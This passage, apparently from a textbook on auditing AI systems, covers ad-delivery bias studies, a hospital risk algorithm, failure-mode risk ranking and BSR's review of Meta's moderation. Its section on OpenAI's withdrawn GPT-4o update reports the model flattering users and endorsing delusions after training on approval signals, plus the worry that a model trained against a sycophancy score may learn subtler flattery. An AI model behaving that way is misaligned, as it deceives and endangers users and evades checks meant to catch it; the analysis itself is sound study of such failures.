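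They first used plain ads with a logo or a picture of the campus. In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. They then used the colleges' real ads, in which the for-profit colleges mostly showed Black faces and the public colleges mostly showed white faces. The skew grew for every pair. In one comparison of Strayer University and Colorado State, for example, it grew from 7 to 11 percentage points.

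Three more tests used private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or student recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. The difference in racial makeup was significant for two of the three private universities.

These pairs are less closely matched than the delivery jobs. A college's name may be more familiar to one group than another, and Imana and colleagues chose colleges whose enrolment already differed by race. They reduced the problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising far from campus, but acknowledge that outsiders have limited control over such differences. The plain ads show that Meta's algorithm responded to something associated with the colleges, but they don't show whether it was past clicks, past targeting by for-profit colleges or familiarity with the name.

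### Replacing one part of the system

An auditor with access to a system's data and design can replace a component and measure again. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used this method on software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital studied, patients whose risk scores were in roughly the top 3 percent qualified automatically. The software did not use race as an input, but at that cutoff Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

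The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Health care spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' needs. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of those predictions would have passed the software, because actual costs at the median risk score were similar, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

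To test the effect of predicting cost, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model ranked as highest risk:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
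| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose.

The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but that comes from a different calculation. In the original software's ranking, the researchers hypothetically replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of changing the prediction.

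The researchers had built the three models themselves, so the commercial software might have behaved differently. Its developer therefore repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the software to predict a combination of health and cost, this excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later release.

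*Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) names Optum as the developer and reports that the company called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems don't select patients on cost alone. Doctors at this hospital did have a say over many patients, but they made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent, and it would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

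### Harm that arises between components

Parts that work well separately can cause harm together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems fit together. Harm can arise between two components, as when a data transfer garbles patient records before they reach a diagnostic model. It can also arise between a system and its users, for instance if doctors rely on the model for decisions it wasn't designed for, or between two AI systems.

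Suppose one model summarises patient records and another uses the summaries to predict heart attacks. The summaries read well, and the second model is accurate on full records, so both pass their own tests. But if a summary omits a past heart attack, the predicted risk will be too low. To find the fault, an auditor can give the second model the full record and then the summary. If the predicted risk is 30 percent with the record and 10 percent with the summary, the summary accounts for the difference.

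Few auditors work this way. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3 percent assess the full system. About two-thirds of the documents they reviewed proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers, which is a serious gap when the faulty part belongs to another company. They searched for documents in November 2024, so the review misses most recent work.

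Sometimes the cause of harm lies outside the model. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, unexpectedly lost its access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed that risk.

### Tracing organisational causes

Experiments might show that the hiring software rejects people with career breaks, but they can't show why the vendor released it in that state. An investigator can start to find out why by building a timeline from records made at the time, such as code changes, test reports and emails. Suppose the vendor's engineers added career history to the model on May 3, ran a bias test on the old version on May 10, and released the new version on May 12.

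Interviews can help explain the mistake. An engineer might say that the test takes a week and managers wouldn't move the release date, while a manager might say that nobody asked to delay it. The investigator should interview them separately and check both accounts against the records, because people who know the outcome tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

Auditors can compare past releases to look for possible factors. If the vendor tested the wrong version in 6 of 10 rushed releases but only 1 of 20 others, time pressure is a plausible factor. Rushed releases may also have been bigger or had less experienced teams, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

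Hazard analysis is a way of working out how a harm could happen, ideally before it does. One form is the fault tree, which starts with the harm and works backwards. In this case, women lose interviews if the model penalises career breaks *and* the bias test misses it *and* recruiters don't review the rejected applicants. The test could miss the problem because it ran on the wrong version *or* because none of the test résumés had a career break. The investigator can then look for evidence of each condition. Davis and colleagues discuss a proposal to use fault trees to follow errors from one AI component to the next.

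Fault trees can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If the bias test and the recruiters each miss 10 percent of problems independently, only 1 percent will get past both. But if the vendor trains the recruiters on the same résumés that it uses in the test, the recruiters may well overlook the same problems as the test.

### The trouble with a single root cause

A harm can have several causes, but investigators often look for the "root cause", a term that suggests there is only one. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to deal with the errors it could cause. Better review or better training might have prevented the crashes, so calling either failure the root cause would hide the other.

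The harm from the hospital software also required two factors. Predicting cost would have caused little racial bias if spending had been equal for equally ill patients, and the unequal spending would have mattered much less if the software had predicted illness well. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests possible human factors, which it infers from the outcome. Data scientists may not have seen the problem with using cost, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment.

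Factors that interact can also fool an auditor who tests them one at a time. Suppose a penalty for career breaks costs women 2 interviews by itself, and so does a rule that recruiters read only the first page of results. Together they cost 15, because the penalty pushes many women just off the first page. An auditor who adds each factor separately to a clean system will find a loss of 2 both times and may dismiss both. One who starts from the system in use and removes either factor will find that it saves 13. The savings add up to 26, more than the 15 interviews lost, so dividing the blame into percentages that total 100 makes no sense. The auditor has to test all four combinations. (OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined in this way in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.)

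Sometimes one factor is enough to explain an impact. In the test with transparent pictures, only the picture differed, and it changed who saw the ad. People also use "root cause" for whichever factor is easiest to fix. The developer of the hospital software could change what it predicted but couldn't make American health care equal. That was a good reason to change the prediction first, but it doesn't make the choice of prediction the only cause.

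### When an auditor can say "caused"

To say that a factor caused a harm, an auditor needs evidence that the harm occurred and that the factor was already present in the system people used. Changing the factor, and as little else as possible, should reduce the harm by more than chance would. The auditor also has to rule out the most plausible other explanations.

For the hiring software, the auditor could remove the career breaks from the 100 résumés that have them and run the software again. If it now selects 40 of those 80 women and 10 of the 20 men, it selects 100 of the 200 applicants of each sex, and the gap disappears. Removing a break can also change other parts of the résumé. Filling it with another job adds experience, while closing it by shifting dates makes the applicant's career start later. If several different edits give the same result, the auditor can fairly say that the software's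 response to career breaks caused the gap in selection.

That still doesn't show that any particular woman missed out on a job because of the system, since she might have failed the interview anyway. Similarly, the ad studies give strong evidence that Facebook's delivery system skewed who saw an ad, but they didn't track whether anyone got a job, a home or a degree.

Investigators can't rerun a company's decisions with a later deadline to see whether time pressure caused a harm. They can reasonably write that it "contributed" if records from the time show how it led to a missed test, and if unhurried releases went better. If the only evidence is what people remembered afterwards, they should write only that it "may have contributed."

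## How OpenAI explained the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI published two explanations and named several contributing factors, but gave no data for any of them.

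### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. When one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

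By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said little else about the cause. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". On May 2, OpenAI published a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. Willison (2025) was much happier with this account.

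### What changed in training

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and some count for more than others. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

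honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 0.4 it scores lower, 0.68 to 0.72, although it still scores higher on the main signal. OpenAI believes something like this happened. It says the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift bigger.

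These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights or scores. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It could have tested whether the thumbs signal caused the flattery by training the same update without that signal and comparing the two models, but it reported no such test.

Other research makes the explanation plausible. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy to training signals that reward agreeable answers over correct ones. People also seem to like flattery. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes an experiment by Stanford researchers with 2,405 people, published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. A reward signal built from users' approval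 could easily reflect that preference.

OpenAI had even weaker evidence about memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. OpenAI also listed "fresher data" among the changes but didn't explain how that might lead to sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspected that together they caused harm. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models. OpenAI says it tests small adjustments separately before merging them, so it probably had some of these models already. OpenAI didn't report how much any of these models flattered users.

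The explanation also leaves out the version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version dated from late March, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Since a reward signal introduced in April can't explain flattery in March, the factors OpenAI named explain, at most, why the problem got worse.

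Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Sycophantic versions were in use through the spring and summer, so these cases can't simply be attributed to an update that lasted less than a week.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The evidence about the release decision is better, because OpenAI was describing its own actions, often to its discredit, and employees gave the Times much the same account.

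OpenAI says that its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI published no scores. Good results can explain why managers approved the update, but they didn't cause the flattery. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both measured what pleased users.

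Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told the Times that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem outside the formal testing. The channel's dated messages would show whether managers overruled a vague concern or a specific warning. OpenAI admits that it was wrong to put the users' reaction ahead of the testers' doubts.

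OpenAI also admits that it had no release test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Even so, a test might not have stopped the release. Managers had already overruled the testers' doubts, and they could have ignored a bad score too if nobody had agreed beforehand what score would block the release.

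### A rule without a test

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how its models should behave, and the version dated April 11, 2025, two weeks before the release, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

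One example is a user's haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. An answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer that only praised the soggy cereal cafe would presumably break it too.

The section has no measure or threshold, but an auditor could turn the part about facts into a criterion. The auditor might ask the model 500 factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and fail the model if the facts in its answers change in more than 2 percent of the pairs. Praise is harder to test because someone has to decide how much the work deserves.

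Ten weeks before the update, OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had begun collecting prompts to test each principle in the Model Spec. But it had not made a sycophancy test part of its release process, so a model could break the rule against sycophancy without managers learning of it from a test result.

Outsiders can run such tests. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications. They found gaps of up to 20 percent, even when each developer's own model was the judge. *SpecEval* cites the GPT-4o update as a reason for third-party audits.

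### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI has kept several of the promises it made in April and May, at least in part.

- **Testing for sycophancy before release.** OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the new model in August, includes results from a sycophancy test and from an early trial with real users.
- **Changing the training.** For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.
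- **Measuring how well models follow the Model Spec.** In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent, the fast version of GPT-5 on 82 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. There are fewer than three prompts for each part, so the suite can't say much about any single rule. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, 89 percent.
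- **Testing other kinds of behaviour.** OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, among other things.
- **Telling users more about smaller updates.** OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives safety results for a 2026 update to an existing model, including new tests for teenagers.
- **Giving users more control.** By late 2025, users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

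OpenAI also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the user trials look good. Outsiders can hardly check whether it keeps this promise, because a blocked launch might leave no public trace. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make sure their models follow their specifications, as well as report how well the models follow them.

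### Whether flattery fell

In OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In the early trial, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI didn't say how common it had been, so the 69 percent drop could be from 10 percent of answers to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn.

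OpenAI trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score, so the model might have learned to flatter in ways the score missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this as a longer-term worry but accepts that making obvious flattery subtler is a large improvement for now.

GPT-5 also did better in outside tests, although these measured how it responded to people in distress, which is only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that it did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

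Other companies' models are sycophantic too. The Stanford team behind the apology experiment also tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Lee, people approved of the user's behaviour 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The team also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters thought the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. An average across 11 models doesn't show whether OpenAI's models improved.

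One score isn't enough to answer the question either. *PARROT* (2025) describes a benchmark with separate tests for picking sides, mirroring the user, accepting delusions and judging an idea differently depending on whose it is. The correlations between these tests were below 0.3, so a model's result on one explains less than a tenth of the variation in another (0.3² = 0.09). A model could stop praising bad poems and still go along with delusions. Flattery of the kind OpenAI measured probably did fall with GPT-5, but there is much less evidence of a fall in other kinds or in later models.

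### How this differed from an audit

OpenAI investigated itself, chose which questions to answer and controlled the evidence. Even an internal audit needs assessors who are separate from the engineers, and OpenAI didn't say who had done the work. It acknowledged that the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but didn't report how often the withdrawn model broke that rule. An auditor would have needed that figure to reach a finding, and would also have asked for the trial results, the testers' messages and the versions of the model that had only some of the update's changes.

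In 2026, OpenAI gave a more convincing explanation of a less serious problem, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond that personality. OpenAI still didn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared, but it gave figures for the main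 steps in its explanation, which it never did for the flattery.

Outsiders have also begun to review OpenAI's explanations. OpenAI found that its automatic graders had accidentally scored models' written reasoning during some training, and it published an analysis of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis, after discussions with OpenAI staff. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update came with a comparable outside review.

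## Ranking risks and writing recommendations

Audits usually turn up more faults than anyone can fix at once. The hiring software might penalise career breaks, misread scanned résumés and crash on long ones, while the vendor has enough engineers to fix only one of these this month. The auditor has to work out which fault matters most, then recommend a repair in terms somebody can act on.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

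Engineers often rank faults by failure mode and effects analysis, which Raji and colleagues also built into their five-stage internal audit. Take hospital software that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. The team assessing it would work through these steps:

1. List the ways each part of the system could fail, with the likely cause and the effect on patients.
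2. Score the severity of each failure from 1 to 10. On the scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a failure scores 1 if the customer probably won't notice it, 4 to 6 if it causes discomfort or annoyance, and 7 or 8 if the product doesn't work. Teams generally keep 9 and 10 for danger to life or a breach of the law.
3. Score occurrence, from 1 for a failure that almost never happens to 10 for one that happens constantly.
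4. Score detection, from 1 if existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure before it does harm to 10 if they almost certainly won't. A high score therefore means that the failure is hard to detect.
5. Multiply the three scores. The result, called the risk priority number, lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the highest.

Two of the failures might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
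|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software leaves a collapsed lung at the back of the queue | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The software moves healthy scans to the front, which wastes a few minutes each time | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

The false alarms score more than twice as high, so the team would fix them first, although the missed lung could kill someone.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The scores are ordinal, meaning they put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could keep the ten severity levels in the same order and relabel the top two as 90 and 100. The missed lung would then score 90 × 2 × 3 = 540 and move to the top of the list, though nothing at the hospital had changed.

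Very different failures can also get the same number. Quality Digest compares a failure scored 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, but the first failure can kill a customer, while the second is at worst a minor annoyance.

Real frequencies would help more than scores like 54 and 120, because they show a trade-off that people can sensibly debate. Suppose the software misses one collapsed lung in every 100,000 scans and raises a false alarm on one scan in 500. That makes 200 false alarms for each missed collapse. If each false alarm takes five minutes of a radiologist's time, the hospital is weighing about 17 hours of work against a possible death.

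### Putting severity first

In their joint handbook, the US and German car industry bodies replaced the risk priority number with a method called action priority. A table rates each of the 1,000 combinations of the three scores as high, medium or low, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (AIAG and VDA, 2019). According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, if the rating is high, the team must either recommend an improvement or record why the existing controls are acceptable. The handbook recommends doing the same for a medium rating, and the team can choose whether to do so for a low one.

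The table separates the two failures that tied at 240, rating the lethal one high and the annoying one medium. But it still rates the missed lung, scored 9, 2 and 3, below the false alarms. The missed lung comes out low because it is rare and radiologists catch most cases, while the false alarms come out medium. Under an older rule, which Quality Digest also describes, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its risk priority number, so the missed lung would qualify.

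Such a rule is less useful when most failures are grave. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores 12 causes of failure in a clinic that uses AI, and gives seven of them a severity of 10. The clinic would have to rank those seven some other way. The multiplied scores are a poor alternative, because they rank feeding the AI unsuitable input (severity 5, score 30) above staff applying a treatment wrongly (severity 10, score 20).

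### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Xiaoxuan Liu et al., 2022) adapts failure mode and effects analysis to medical AI. The auditor starts from the clinical task, considers what errors the software could make, maps the components that might contribute, and anticipates what each error could do to a patient. The auditor then tests for those errors by looking for patterns in the software's mistakes, comparing its performance across groups of patients, and trying inputs designed to make it fail.

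Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the co-authors, also helped audit software that detects hip fractures. The software was very accurate overall but made more mistakes on patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. These patients are uncommon, so the problem could easily rank low because of a low occurrence score, even though a missed fracture is just as serious for them as for anyone else.

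Later work has gone beyond medicine. *TAI-PRM*, a framework for managing risk in industrial AI projects, sorts the causes of failure into physical, social, data, user interface and algorithmic. A team that looked only for algorithmic causes would miss, for example, a worker who misuses a robot because nobody provided a tutorial.

Occurrence scores are mostly guesses until people use the system. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began building its own algorithms in 2019 and started monitoring them in earnest in 2024, with a risk and hazard analysis for each algorithm. Such a team can use the frequencies it observes during monitoring to correct its first estimates.

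### Severity under the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a different way to rank harms. A company judges severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how fully the victims can be restored to their earlier position). If it can't address every harm at once, it starts with the most severe and those that would become impossible to repair if it waited. Likelihood also counts for harms that haven't happened yet, as it does when very large platforms assess risks under the EU Digital Services Act, but a severe harm doesn't lose priority just because it is unlikely.

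The two methods would rank the missed lung differently. A death is grave and irreversible, so the Guiding Principles rank it above any amount of wasted time. They also concern harm to people, whereas an engineering scale may count a customer's dissatisfaction.

None of the three engineering scores measures remediability. If a platform wrongly removes a holiday photo, it can restore the photo a week later with little lost. If it removes a call to a peaceful protest, restoring the post after the protest is useless. A team could account for this in its severity score, but nothing in the method prompts it to.

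A rare error can also have a wide scope, because one mistake can affect many people. In May 2021, as violence grew around the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Facebook's search results stopped showing the hashtag #AlAqsa. A contractor's employee had added it to a list of blocked terms while copying from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. An engineer might score this 7 for severity, 1 for occurrence and, because nobody was vetting new entries, 9 for detection. Multiplied together, these give 63, about half the score of the X-ray software's false alarms. Under the Guiding Principles, the error would rank high because it hid posts about one of Islam's holiest sites when people most needed them.

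### BSR's assessment of Meta

The account of the hashtag error comes from *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, a report that Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) published in September 2022. BSR had earlier studied Facebook's role in Myanmar. Meta commissioned the report, which also responded to a recommendation from its Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board wanted an independent organisation to determine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, but didn't define bias.

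BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the violence, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data. It found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, political participation and right to non-discrimination. Over-enforcement (wrongly removing posts or penalising accounts) was greater for Arabic content, even after BSR adjusted for the number of speakers, while under-enforcement (leaving up posts that broke Meta's rules) was greater for Hebrew content. Both errors occurred in both languages. For example, Meta wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and left up some incitement against Israelis.

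BSR published no rates for any of this because it judged that the data weren't good enough for formal disclosure. It also had no figures on how much content in each language broke the rules. Meta's systems proactively flagged a much higher share of Arabic than Hebrew content, but that could partly reflect a difference in what people posted. The wrongful removals are stronger evidence of harm because they are mistakes regardless of how common violations were. BSR warned readers not to treat the report as an audit.

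BSR's report on Meta found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral policies affected some people more than others. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the report but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR found no evidence of intent in its interviews and data, but these can't rule it out.

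### The factors BSR named

Meta had a classifier (software that sorts content automatically) for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contract moderators in the weeks before the violence. BSR considered these the main reasons Meta under-enforced its rules on Hebrew content.

Over-enforcement in Arabic had other likely causes. Meta may have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for that dialect, partly because Meta had trained them on reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes. BSR called these "possible root causes" and told Meta to investigate further. Meta could have tested the first cause by giving the same posts to reviewers who knew the dialect and reviewers who didn't, then comparing their errors.

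Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals also mattered. It banned praise of groups on a list based partly on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim organisations. The policy made no exception for praising what Hamas did as the government of Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by discussing their own politics. Penalties for breaking the rule were unusually steep.

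The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers for either language. When it wrongly removed a post, the user also got a "strike", and strikes could make an account harder to find. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but users who hadn't appealed still had theirs when BSR reported.

These factors need separate fixes. A Hebrew classifier would narrow the gap between the languages by removing more Hebrew posts, but it wouldn't prevent any wrongful removals of Palestinian posts.

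### The 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations to Meta. Several concern its policy on dangerous organisations, including one to match the penalty to the offence. BSR also recommended that Meta explain its decisions to users, send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, build working Hebrew classifiers, vet additions to blocklists, and publish how often governments ask it to use its own rules to remove legal content.

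BSR set out to give Meta "prioritized" recommendations, but the published list has no severity ratings and hardly any deadlines. Six of the 21 recommendations begin by asking Meta to review, assess or determine something, so Meta could largely satisfy them by reaching any conclusion. Three more ask Meta to continue work already under way.

Some serious findings have no clear matching recommendation. People told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks. Physical violence would rank near the top under the Guiding Principles, yet no recommendation mentions WhatsApp, perhaps because Meta can't read its encrypted messages. BSR also didn't explicitly recommend that Meta find and cancel the wrongful strikes that remained on people's accounts.

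In its reply, Meta (2022) promised to implement ten recommendations fully and four in part, and to study whether another six were feasible. It rejected only the recommendation to pay for public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added that neither its reply nor any steps it took meant that it accepted BSR's findings.

Meta then published three progress reports. The first two put four recommendations that Meta said it had already met by September 2022 in the same category as those it had rejected. The table counts them as implemented throughout, as the last report does:

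| Progress report | Implemented, according to Meta | In progress | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

In the last report, Meta (2025) describes all 16 as "fully implemented". But it counts a recommendation as "complete" if Meta fully or partly implemented its own commitment, which was sometimes narrower than what BSR asked for. For example, BSR wanted more staff to handle urgent reports from civil society groups and governments, and Meta agreed only in part. It marked the recommendation complete after clarifying what the reporting channel was for and improving its tools, but didn't say whether it had added staff.

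Some of the changes were substantial. Meta (2023) reported that users would lose the ability to post at their seventh strike instead of their second, which made each wrongful strike less damaging. Meta (2024) described a narrower ban on praise for dangerous organisations, with more room for political discussion. In November 2024 Meta also began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. It expected this to reduce errors but gave no error rates from before or after the change.

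By December 2025, Meta had dropped a plan to track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, because it had other priorities. Such figures could have helped settle a later dispute, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The recommendation on government requests was still in progress. Biddle (2026) had to rely on company records to report that Israel had urged Meta to remove posts supporting Iran, in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*.

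### What happened in the next war

Meta marked the Hebrew classifier complete in September 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, hateful comments surged on Instagram. According to *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023), Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

Meta's software normally had to be 80 percent certain that a comment broke the rules before removing it. Meta lowered this threshold to 40 percent for several countries in the region, and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories alone. A comment that the software rated 30 percent likely to break the rules could stay up if it came from Israel but not if it came from Gaza. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson explained the change by saying that more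 comments from the Palestinian territories were breaking the rules.

Even if those percentages were accurate, 60 to 75 percent of the additional comments removed, which were rated between 25 and 40 percent, would have broken no rule. If the software was also less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected, that share could have been even higher. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) describes objections from Muslim employees.

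Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) concluded that Meta had not delivered on its commitments. It documented 1,050 cases of suppressed content from October and November 2023, and in 1,049 of them the content supported Palestine. Users submitted most of these cases in response to a public appeal, so the figures don't measure how common suppression was or how it compared between the two sides. The cases do suggest a limit to BSR's recommendations, because most of the posts were in English and better handling of Arabic dialects wouldn't have helped them.

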